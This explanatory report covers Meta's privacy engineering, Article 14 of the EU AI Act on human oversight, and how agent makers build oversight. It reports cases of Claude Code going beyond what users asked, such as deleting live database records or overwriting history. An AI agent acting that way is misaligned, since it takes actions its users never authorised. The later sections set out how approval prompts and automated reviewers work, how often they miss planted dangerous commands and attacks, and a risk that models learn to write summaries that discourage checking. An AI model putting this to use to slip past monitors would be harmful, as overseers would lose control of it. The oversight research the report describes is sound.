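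By 2025, according to Meta, the system controlled access to millions of datasets in the warehouse and checked tens of millions of data flows a day. These figures don't show what share of Meta's data the system covered. Some systems still used point checks. Programs written in ordinary programming languages were harder to analyse than queries, so for some of them Meta had gone back to keeping the data separate. Engineers also needed an extra process to keep the rules consistent when data moved between the web services and the warehouse.

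Policy Zones turns one by-design principle, purpose limitation, into something engineers can test. Waye (2025) lists "translating high-level privacy restrictions to code" among the main challenges, as one would expect on the translation view. But, as Koops and Leenes argued, a person still has to decide which purposes are compatible. If Meta's lawyers wrongly classed one purpose as a kind of another, Policy Zones would still enforce their decision.

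The system doesn't make Meta collect less data, either. It lets the company keep restricted and unrestricted data in the same warehouse and reuse both more easily, which the engineers present as an advantage. Meta's users have to trust the company with the data and with the rules, whereas in the road toll design the operator never received the driver's route.

### From human reviewers to automated decisions

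While engineers automated the control of data, managers moved to automate the reviews before launch. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before a product team could release it. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with requirements to meet before launch.

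Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex questions. The case for this is fairly strong, because people who review 1,400 items a month can't study each one closely, and they have more time for the rest if software handles the routine changes. Software may also apply the same rule more consistently than tired reviewers do.

Critics inside and outside the company worried about who would now look for problems. A former Meta executive told NPR that launching more products with less scrutiny would create higher risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said that most engineers and product managers were not privacy experts, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-ticking. A team that has overlooked a data flow will also leave it out of its questionnaire answers, and a model that reads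 only those answers can't detect it.

Policy Zones could catch that mistake if someone had labelled the data correctly. But engineers can't use it to judge whether a feature should exist, whether a default will surprise people or whether a child might be at risk. Ireland objected to public contact details on children's Instagram accounts, a feature that worked as designed.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the risk organisation that ran the reviews. According to Business Insider, Protti told staff that the company had replaced many manual reviews with a more automated process and no longer needed as many people in some areas. The 2026 version of Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* repeats the figures Protti gave in January 2025, more than $8 billion and over 3,000 people, so it can't be used to measure the effect of the cuts.

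Meta's wider experience with automation in 2026 gives some reason for caution about automating privacy review. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that the company considered cutting some teams by up to 60% and having AI agents do the work, but called off a second round of layoffs when the agents underdelivered. That plan was company-wide, and nobody has published an error rate for the automated privacy reviews or the human reviews they replaced.

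Courts and state governments also put new pressure on Meta in 2026. In August it agreed to pay $17 billion to settle a case about children's use of Facebook and Instagram. Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion* that the settlement requires Meta to limit users under 18 to two hours a day, block them between midnight and 6 a.m. and offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. A parent with a test account can check most of these requirements.

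In October a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's 2019 penalty, after a jury found that it had deceived users about privacy and content, according to the Associated Press's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach* (2026). The case dealt with Cambridge Analytica and provides little evidence about Meta's current software, but the penalty makes it much more expensive to promise users something that the code doesn't do.

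### How much the order caused

The 2020 order very probably caused the reviews before launch. It required them, set a deadline and exposed executives to personal liability if they falsely certified compliance. The privacy staff grew roughly tenfold in the four years after the settlement. Protti writes that Meta's privacy infrastructure is "due, in large part," to the agreement, and Swift (2021) reports that he told the FTC in 2021 that the order had been a "watershed moment". He had reasons to credit the order, since the first statement appeared in a post promoting the programme and the second in a letter to the regulator, but companies don't usually like to admit that the government made them act.

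The 2012 order also required a privacy programme and outside assessments, for the same company under the same chief executive, and the FTC later alleged that the programme was inadequate. Protti has said that in the summer of 2019 Meta realised it needed to invest about ten times as much in privacy. The contrast supports the authority view, because an open duty had much more effect once it came with a large penalty, a point at which products had to stop for review, and executives answerable for the result. Nobody can tell which of these mattered most. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had also frightened the company's managers, and Protti dates the investment from Mark Zuckerberg's announcement of a "privacy-focused" strategy, a few months before the settlement.

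The order's influence on Policy Zones is less certain. The order restricted the use of security phone numbers and some other data, but it didn't impose a general rule of purpose limitation. European law does, and Meta's engineers call purpose limitation "a core data protection principle", which is the language of the GDPR. Irish fines gave the company another reason to take European law seriously. The leaked memo also described the problem in terms of regulators' expectations rather than one American order. But the engineers don't attribute the system to any particular law in their published accounts, and Meta had to satisfy many at once.

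Business needs probably explain why Meta chose this design. It could have enforced purpose limitation by storing data for different purposes separately. That would have made it harder to reuse data for advertising, analysis and AI, so the engineers looked for a way to enforce restrictions while keeping the data together. Protti says the privacy infrastructure gives Meta "a competitive edge" because the company can release products faster. A company that expects hundreds of privacy rules has a good commercial reason to build one system for all of them, but it would have much less reason to do so without the rules.

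Meta's size also makes the case weak evidence about what Article 25 achieves at an ordinary firm. Meta's engineers turned to Policy Zones because point checks failed across dozens of systems and millions of datasets. A company with one database and five programmers could probably manage with a list of permissions and careful code review, and it could not assign a thousand engineers to a single restriction. The case shows that a very rich company under heavy pressure can build purpose limitation into its software.

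Without the legal requirements, Meta would clearly have decided differently about the reviews and probably about Policy Zones, though several laws contributed to the latter. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the paperwork view, because software that stops a program from running is more than symbolic, even if Meta also produced a great deal of paperwork.

Outsiders still can't tell how much protection users gained. Meta has not published how many prohibited uses Policy Zones has blocked, how often engineers obtain exceptions or how much of its data has no label. Nobody outside the company has compared how it handled a particular kind of data before and after Policy Zones. The assessors are in the best position to find out, but the public has seen only heavily redacted versions of their work.

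## What the law asks of human oversight over AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Some agents fall under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Unlike Article 25 of the GDPR, Article 14 has no enforcement record, because the EU has postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest.

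Under the Act, the provider is the party that develops a system, and the deployer is the party that uses it professionally. Suppose a software company sells an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and emails the ones it rejects. The company is the provider, and an employer that buys the agent is the deployer.

### Article 14 clause by clause

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Paragraph 2 says this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both from intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If the software company can foresee that busy employers will let the agent send rejections nobody has read, it has to take that into account.

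Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software company could make the agent hold every rejection for a day before sending it, which works even if the employer does nothing. Or it could advise employers to have someone check a sample of the rejections.

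Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give the people who oversee it.

| Ability | What Article 14 asks for | What it could mean for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Knowing the system's capacities and limits, and monitoring it for faults | A recruiter knows that the agent ranks career changers badly, and can see a sudden rise in rejections |
| Resist over-reliance | Remaining aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much | She knows that she is likely to accept a ranking without checking it |
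| Interpret | Reading the output correctly, with the tools available | She can tell whether a score of 80 describes the candidate or the agent's confidence |
| Override | Deciding not to use the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output | She can put a rejected candidate back on the list |
| Stop | Interrupting the system with a "stop" button or similar, so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt the agent without leaving candidates with contradictory emails |

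Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration and border authorities are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Compared with Article 25

Article 14 is more specific than Article 25 about what the system must make possible. It requires a way to stop the system and a way to override its output, and a tester can check both.

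Article 14 puts the design duty on the developer, who must meet it before the product goes on sale, whereas Article 25 does not cover firms that only write the software.

Article 14's standard is about as open-ended as Article 25's and uses much the same words, "effective" and "appropriate". Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch, how quickly a stop button should work or what counts as properly understanding a system. Unlike Article 25, it doesn't mention cost or the state of the art, though a provider could still raise cost when arguing about what is proportionate.

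The clause on over-reliance is weaker than it first appears because it requires only awareness of automation bias. A recruiter can know about the bias and still approve every ranking. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this clause and finds that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

Article 14 also has no counterpart to Article 25's separate rule on defaults. It requires the system to make oversight possible, but doesn't specify which oversight features must be on when the deployer first installs the system.

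### Which agents it covers

The Act does not define "agent". It regulates AI systems, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the duties that apply to an agent depend on where it works, what it does and whose rights it affects, rather than on how its developers built it. A system counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. It also counts if its intended use is in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and the administration of justice.

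The recruitment agent is therefore high-risk. An accounting agent becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, and a customer service agent does if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. For coding agents, Nannini and colleagues list transparency duties and a separate EU law on product cybersecurity, but no high-risk category. Article 14 therefore covers a simple program for sorting CVs but may not cover a coding agent that could do a great deal of damage with its access to a company's servers.

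General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the same product can write a poem or rank job applicants. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to avoid the duty if other material, such as an advertisement promoting the agent for hiring, indicates that customers could well use the system for high-risk purposes.

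A provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses can stay outside Article 14. If a customer then turns the agent into a recruitment tool, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the design duty. The original developer normally has to help by sharing documentation and giving access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. In that case, the customer would have to build oversight into another company's agent without that company's help.

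In a 2023 study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, specialists could not conclusively assign nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI to a category. The EU had not yet settled the final text, but some of the uncertainty remains. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's own staff falls under vocational training, one of the listed areas.

Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers, including human oversight.

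An agent outside the high-risk category may still run on a powerful model whose developer has duties of its own. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such developers lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. But Gardhouse and colleagues found that the code offers little concrete guidance on reducing that risk, and it doesn't discuss measures such as emergency stops.

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

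Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. This regulation is separate from the GDPR amendments still under discussion. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the Annex III areas, such as the recruitment agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

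Gardhouse and colleagues cite late technical standards as a key reason for the delay. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose AI committee draws most of its members from industry. Authorities must presume that a provider complies with the Act if it follows an officially recognised standard, so a company will probably learn more about what to build from the standard than from Article 14.

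In January 2026 the committee had one working draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. It has since split the subject into three parts. Part 1, on logging, entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Part 2 covers transparency. DIN, the German standards body, published Part 3, on human oversight, in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October.

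The table of contents of Part 3 is already more practical than the law. It divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review after the fact. It lists sections on the time an overseer has to react, on overload, and on limits to the risk that remains when a provider leaves measures to the deployer. It also has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. The draft could still change, and regulators have no experience of applying it. Meanwhile, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published its own advice on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

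### Providers design, deployers decide

A provider may leave oversight measures to the deployer, but Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the deployer does not have to adopt them. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*), monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks arise. In the view of Gardhouse and colleagues, none of these duties clearly obliges a deployer to set up a complex oversight arrangement, even if the provider has specified one.

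Suppose the employer names a trained recruiter as overseer and gives her ten minutes a day to check 400 applications, which is a second and a half for each. She can't usefully oversee the agent in that time, even though the provider has designed a good review screen and the employer has appointed a competent person.

The gap may be narrower than Gardhouse and colleagues suggest. Article 26 also requires deployers to give overseers "the necessary support", and an authority could decide that ten minutes is too little. If the provider's instructions make daily checks a condition of use, an employer that skips them is arguably violating those instructions. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when implementing oversight, which seems to imply that they will implement it. But a provider that wants to sell its agent has little reason to write demanding instructions,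 and no court has yet decided how far such instructions bind the deployer.

Some of the deployer's other duties are much clearer. Under paragraph 7 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. An inspector can ask to see the notice, but would find it harder to check whether an overseer had enough time and authority to disagree with the agent.

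Many agents also depend on a third company, which makes the underlying AI model. The employer knows the job and the candidates, the provider of the recruitment agent knows the software, and the model's developer knows most about how the model behaves. The provider has to help employers understand the agent's limits, but some of those limits come from the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model developers don't have to disclose enough for the provider to explain them.

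### Following and stopping an agent in time

Gardhouse and colleagues raise the more basic objection that Article 14 presumes people can follow an agent in real time and halt it or reverse what it did. An agent may act faster than anyone can read, or pass work to other agents. Someone has to define the trigger for an automatic shutdown in advance, which is difficult when the agent works in unfamiliar situations. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to, and the recruitment agent can't unsend 300 rejections. Oversight can also cancel the benefit of using an agent if the employer has to approve every step.

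Article 14 is more flexible than this objection implies. It requires the five abilities only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, and it doesn't require anyone to watch every action. If the recruitment agent held its rejections until the next morning, the recruiter could review them before the agent did anything irreversible. The objection is stronger for an agent that has to act at once, such as one that reroutes power on an electricity grid.

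Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that live supervision has limits and propose doing much of the oversight before and after the agent acts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She would gain little from the agent if she approved each reply, but she could miss a breach of confidentiality if she only reviewed its overall patterns from time to time.

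They suggest that she first write what they call a normative agenda, a set of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must refer a matter back to her. She might forbid the agent to mention unpublished results and require it to pass on every message from a journalist. The agent then works on its own within the agenda. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and revises the agenda for the next round. She still intervenes during the work, but mainly when one of the agenda's conditions is met.

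The proposal draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automation. Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. People are worst at monitoring over long periods, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Baum and colleagues therefore propose that supervisors put more of their effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

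They argue that this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14. The Act's non-binding preamble offers some support. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that the preamble calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The draft standard also has a section on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so its drafters have evidently considered the problem. But an agenda does not replace the stop function that Article 14 lists.

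It also helps only if the agent follows it. Baum and colleagues name four points where the approach can fail. The person may write the wrong rules, the system may translate them badly, the agent may not comply, or the later inspection may miss what happened. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test it on a working agent.

Nannini and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion from the same difficulty. They argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways that nobody can trace. On this reading, the Act keeps such agents out of high-risk uses until someone finds a way to trace the drift.

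### Two ways to test compliance

Providers will mostly judge their own compliance, because the Act does not require a regulator to approve a system before sale and requires an outside assessment only in limited cases. National market surveillance authorities can later demand documents, inspect premises and, under certain conditions, examine the source code. If the same company makes both the agent and the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office enforces the Act instead. The office had about 125 staff for all its work in late 2025.

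*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a system meets Article 14. In one, an auditor uses a checklist to ask whether the overseer has learned about over-reliance and had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but the recruiter who has a second and a half for each application could pass all three checks.

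The alternative is to measure whether overseers catch errors. Overseers monitor the system for a set time while a tester records whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and override the right decisions. For the recruitment agent, a tester could plant 20 wrong decisions among 200 applications. If the recruiter catches 12 of them and wrongly overturns 9 of the 180 correct decisions, she has found 60% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

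Testers can also use such figures to compare designs. Suppose a second recruiter, whose screen shows the agent's reasons, catches 16 of the 20 errors. The new screen looks better, but a difference of four errors between two people could easily be chance, so the tester would need more recruiters and more applications. Langer and colleagues point out that studies like this take money and training in experimental methods. Results from hiring may not apply to medicine, and a company may have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

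Article 14 has no pass mark, so measurement alone would not settle the legal question. Catching 60% of errors might be acceptable for an agent that rarely makes any but not for one that makes hundreds a week. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept a justification the company wrote afterwards. They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. The draft European standard may do something similar, since it has one section on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it.

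Small companies may start with a free online compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools. Most ask the user about an AI system and return a risk category and a list of duties. Ten covered the rules on which systems are high-risk, but only five covered Article 14, on human oversight. The six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers, including the European Commission's, all left it out.

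The researchers also ran six scenarios, including one about a CV-screening tool, through eight of the checkers and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge, such as "may" or "likely". Of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 contained no instruction for the user. None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on an older AI model, but classified the same system as high-risk when running on a newer one.

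Many of these tools are designed only to identify the risk category, and Tao and colleagues consider them useful for early orientation. But a company that relied on one of the questionnaires could learn that its recruitment agent is high-risk without learning that a person must be able to stop it.

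## How agent makers build oversight, and what users do with it

Article 14 does not yet apply, but companies that make AI agents have already had to decide when an agent should ask for permission, what its user can see and how the user can stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records those decisions for 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025.

### What 30 agents offered

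Staufer and colleagues chose products that people could use without programming skills, that could carry out several steps on their own, and that had many users or an important developer. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent. Five mainly operated a web browser, phone or computer, and 13 were platforms on which businesses set up agents for tasks like sales and support. The researchers read public documents and tried demonstrations where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved.

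| Feature | What the public information showed |
|---|---|
| Approval | 3 programming-style agents asked before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands; 4 browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments |
| Live supervision | 5 had a mode for watching critical actions as they happened |
| Record of the work | 10 showed detailed steps and reasoning; 6 showed only a summary of the reasoning |
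| Stopping | 20 documented a way to pause or stop the agent; 4 that ran on their own documented none |
| Safety testing | 25 published no results of internal safety tests; 4 had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the AI model inside it |

The approval counts cover particular groups of products, so they don't add up to a total. HubSpot's business agents, for instance, also required approval by default but could run without it when a change in the customer's data triggered them.

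Much of the table is about what companies disclosed. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that a feature did not exist. So the four products with no documented way to stop them, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n, may have had an undocumented one. Likewise, 135 of the 240 safety entries were empty, but a company can test its agent thoroughly without publishing anything. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received only four substantive replies.

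For a business choosing an agent, an undocumented feature is little better than a missing one, because the business can't train an overseer to use a stop button it doesn't know about. The gaps were largest on business platforms, where Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety entries, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

Users of two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, could not easily step in while the agent was working on a task. Some business platforms let a customer stop all its agents or none. An employer with one faulty recruitment agent might hesitate to stop it if doing so would also shut down customer support.

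### The approval prompt in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only product with public information on all eight of the index's safety topics. Anthropic has also published data on how people use Claude Code's best-known oversight feature, the approval prompt, which asks the user to allow an action before the agent takes it.

Until August 2026, Claude Code showed an approval prompt by default before it ran a command or changed a file. A developer who asked it to fix a failing test might have to approve running the test, editing a file, installing a missing component and running the test again. Users who tired of this could permanently allow certain commands or turn off all prompts.

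According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of all turns took less than about 45 seconds.

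Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy: new users check every step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of safety oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent harm, though some corrections may have prevented it. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

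The agent also provided a check by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic could not tell whether it stopped at the right moments.

The company argued from these findings that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Article 14 doesn't require such approval either.

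### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (early 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic took these rates as a sign that many people were clicking without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. That may well be right, but the rates alone don't prove it.

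Suppose an agent shows a user 1,000 approval prompts, 10 of them for harmful actions, and the user approves 970. The 30 refusals could include all 10 harmful actions or none of them.

| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions refused | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless actions refused | 20 | 30 |
| Harmful actions approved | 0 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

A user with perfect judgement would refuse only the 10 harmful actions and approve the other 99%, which is higher than both the 93% and 97% approval rates. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer harmful actions, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

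People responded differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for a task and asked them to approve it, rejecting 39% of plans. This rate doesn't measure safety either, because a developer may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous. But it suggests that the same users will exercise judgement when the question is large enough to be worth their time.

### Planting a dangerous command

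Measuring oversight requires knowing which actions are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Langer and colleagues had proposed a similar test for Article 14.

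The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also showed the commands to an automated reviewer, an AI system that judges an agent's proposed actions, and the reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused 6 that the reviewer had allowed. Both missed 110. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate did not fall.

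At these rates, people would catch one or two of the 10 harmful actions in the example above, and the automated reviewer would catch about nine. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything they cared about. A developer whose own customer database is at risk might read more carefully.

The reviewer also did somewhat worse on real cases. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the company's staff had asked for. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer correctly classed the action as risky but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite its history. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, few enough that users would seldom notice.

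### Automated review becomes the default

By April 2026, Claude Code users could choose "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts. Routine actions go ahead, but the reviewer blocks actions that look destructive, hard to reverse or aimed at systems other than the user's own. The agent then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the manual prompts return.

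On 14 August Anthropic started making this mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In October it announced that it would do the same in most of its other apps on those plans. Large business customers still had to opt in at first, though the company intended to change their default too. Other agent makers have moved in the same direction. Osmani reports in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that OpenAI's programming agent Codex has a review mode in which a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval.

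#### A better control

One reading is that Anthropic replaced prompts that users learn to approve out of habit with a control that works better. Many users had already stopped relying on manual approval. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Automated review gave these users a check where they had had little or none.

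The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but it is less conclusive than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

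Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

#### A more convenient one

The other reading is that human oversight gave way to convenience. Anthropic told customers that auto mode makes it practical to leave an agent running for hours, and that business users who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes. Anthropic sells the agent, so it gains from both. It could also have tried to regain users' attention, for example by asking fewer, larger questions, since users evidently did think about plans.

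Users who had been reading every prompt could lose the most from the change. Anthropic wrote that for them the automated reviewer was "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These users can turn the prompts back on, and the change didn't affect anyone who had already set their own default. But a new user who never opens the settings will start with an agent that rarely asks for approval.

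Almost all of these figures come from Anthropic, which makes both the agent and the reviewer and also designed the main comparison between the reviewer and people. On that evidence, automated review is safer for users who were clicking through the prompts. Nobody has compared it with attentive experts working on systems they know, and the testers' low score is weak evidence of how such experts would do.

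### How experienced developers supervise agents

A user who no longer approves individual actions can still oversee an agent before and after it works. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they did this. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

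The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed files it must never delete, worked out a plan with it and cut large jobs into pieces small enough to check. One had learned "as a hard lesson" to stay involved, after an agent made an important technical decision and then a different one hours later.

They rarely watched the agent while it worked. The tasks were small, so it usually finished quickly, and a glance at the result seemed enough. When they noticed a mistake partway through, it was often only through an indirect sign, such as a task taking unusually long. Some then found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it.

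Most of their oversight came afterwards, when they reviewed the code. One developer read and approved every line, since colleagues made decisions that depended on his or her knowing exactly what the code did. Others took shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They treated code as correct if it passed its tests.
- They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd.
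- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well.

The last of these is the most worrying, because people check least where they are least able to spot an error. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before, and said the lines "looked legit". Tests are a better safeguard, but only if they cover what the software is supposed to do. An agent that gets a requirement wrong can write a test with the same mistake.

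Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to the difficulty of reviewing agents' code, not to laziness. The agents produced more code than anyone could study, and after each correction developers had to review it all again in case the agent had changed something else. Developers also understood the code less well because they hadn't written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size.

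These were experienced people at companies that could afford the best tools, and they gave their agents fairly small jobs. Longer tasks would make live monitoring more important and the final review harder.

### Does overseeing agents erode the ability to do it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a broader argument that includes both the testers' declining attention and the developers' unfamiliarity with their own code. It claims that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that agent makers contribute by designing for the agent's performance and leaving the user to cope.

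They begin with the demands on the user, who has to pursue a goal, follow a long stream of plans and actions, and judge whether each step is safe. People make repetitive decisions like these quickly and by habit, and find it hard to switch to careful analysis when a rare dangerous one comes up. Over months, the user also gets less practice at the underlying work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

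The companies' training methods could make this worse. If a developer counts approvals as a sign of success and trains the next model on them, a tired user's quick approval rewards the output as if it were good. The model may then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk but do not show that it has happened in a particular product.

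The evidence is stronger for fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's test with planted commands showed that testers' attention dropped within a session, but it could not show whether they would be worse programmers a year later. For evidence of lasting skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, including a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The question matters more as use grows, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

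#### Remedies and objections

Some of the remedies are for the companies that build agents. An agent could ask users to write down their own view before it shows a recommendation, or bundle related actions so people can judge them together. Others are for employers, who could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding overseers for the volume of output they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and giving overseers who miss one a rest, a different task or more training.

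Unlike approval rates, planted errors measure attention directly. But they are also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could use the results to judge performance. People may also dislike tools that make them think harder, so a company that adopted these measures could lose customers to one that didn't.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines, because a search engine only offers results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and because agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. They partly agree that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that the explanation may be wrong.

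The objection that better-behaved AI will make human oversight unnecessary is harder to settle. Mitchell and colleagues reply that developers have not demonstrated such reliability, and that training on human ratings passes the raters' inattention on to the model. Automated reviewers could still catch more than people do, as Anthropic's did with the planted commands. Mitchell and colleagues' own remedies include automated checks and saving people's attention for decisions that need judgement, which is roughly the argument for auto mode.

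Auto mode could still produce the situation Bainbridge described. The manual prompts return only after the reviewer has blocked several actions, when the agent is probably doing something unusual. The user then has to make the hardest decisions of the session after making very few easy ones.

### Who has the job of overseeing

Breaks, training and permission to slow down depend on an employer that has made someone responsible for oversight. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies used AI in their main business. They asked about AI systems in general rather than agents.

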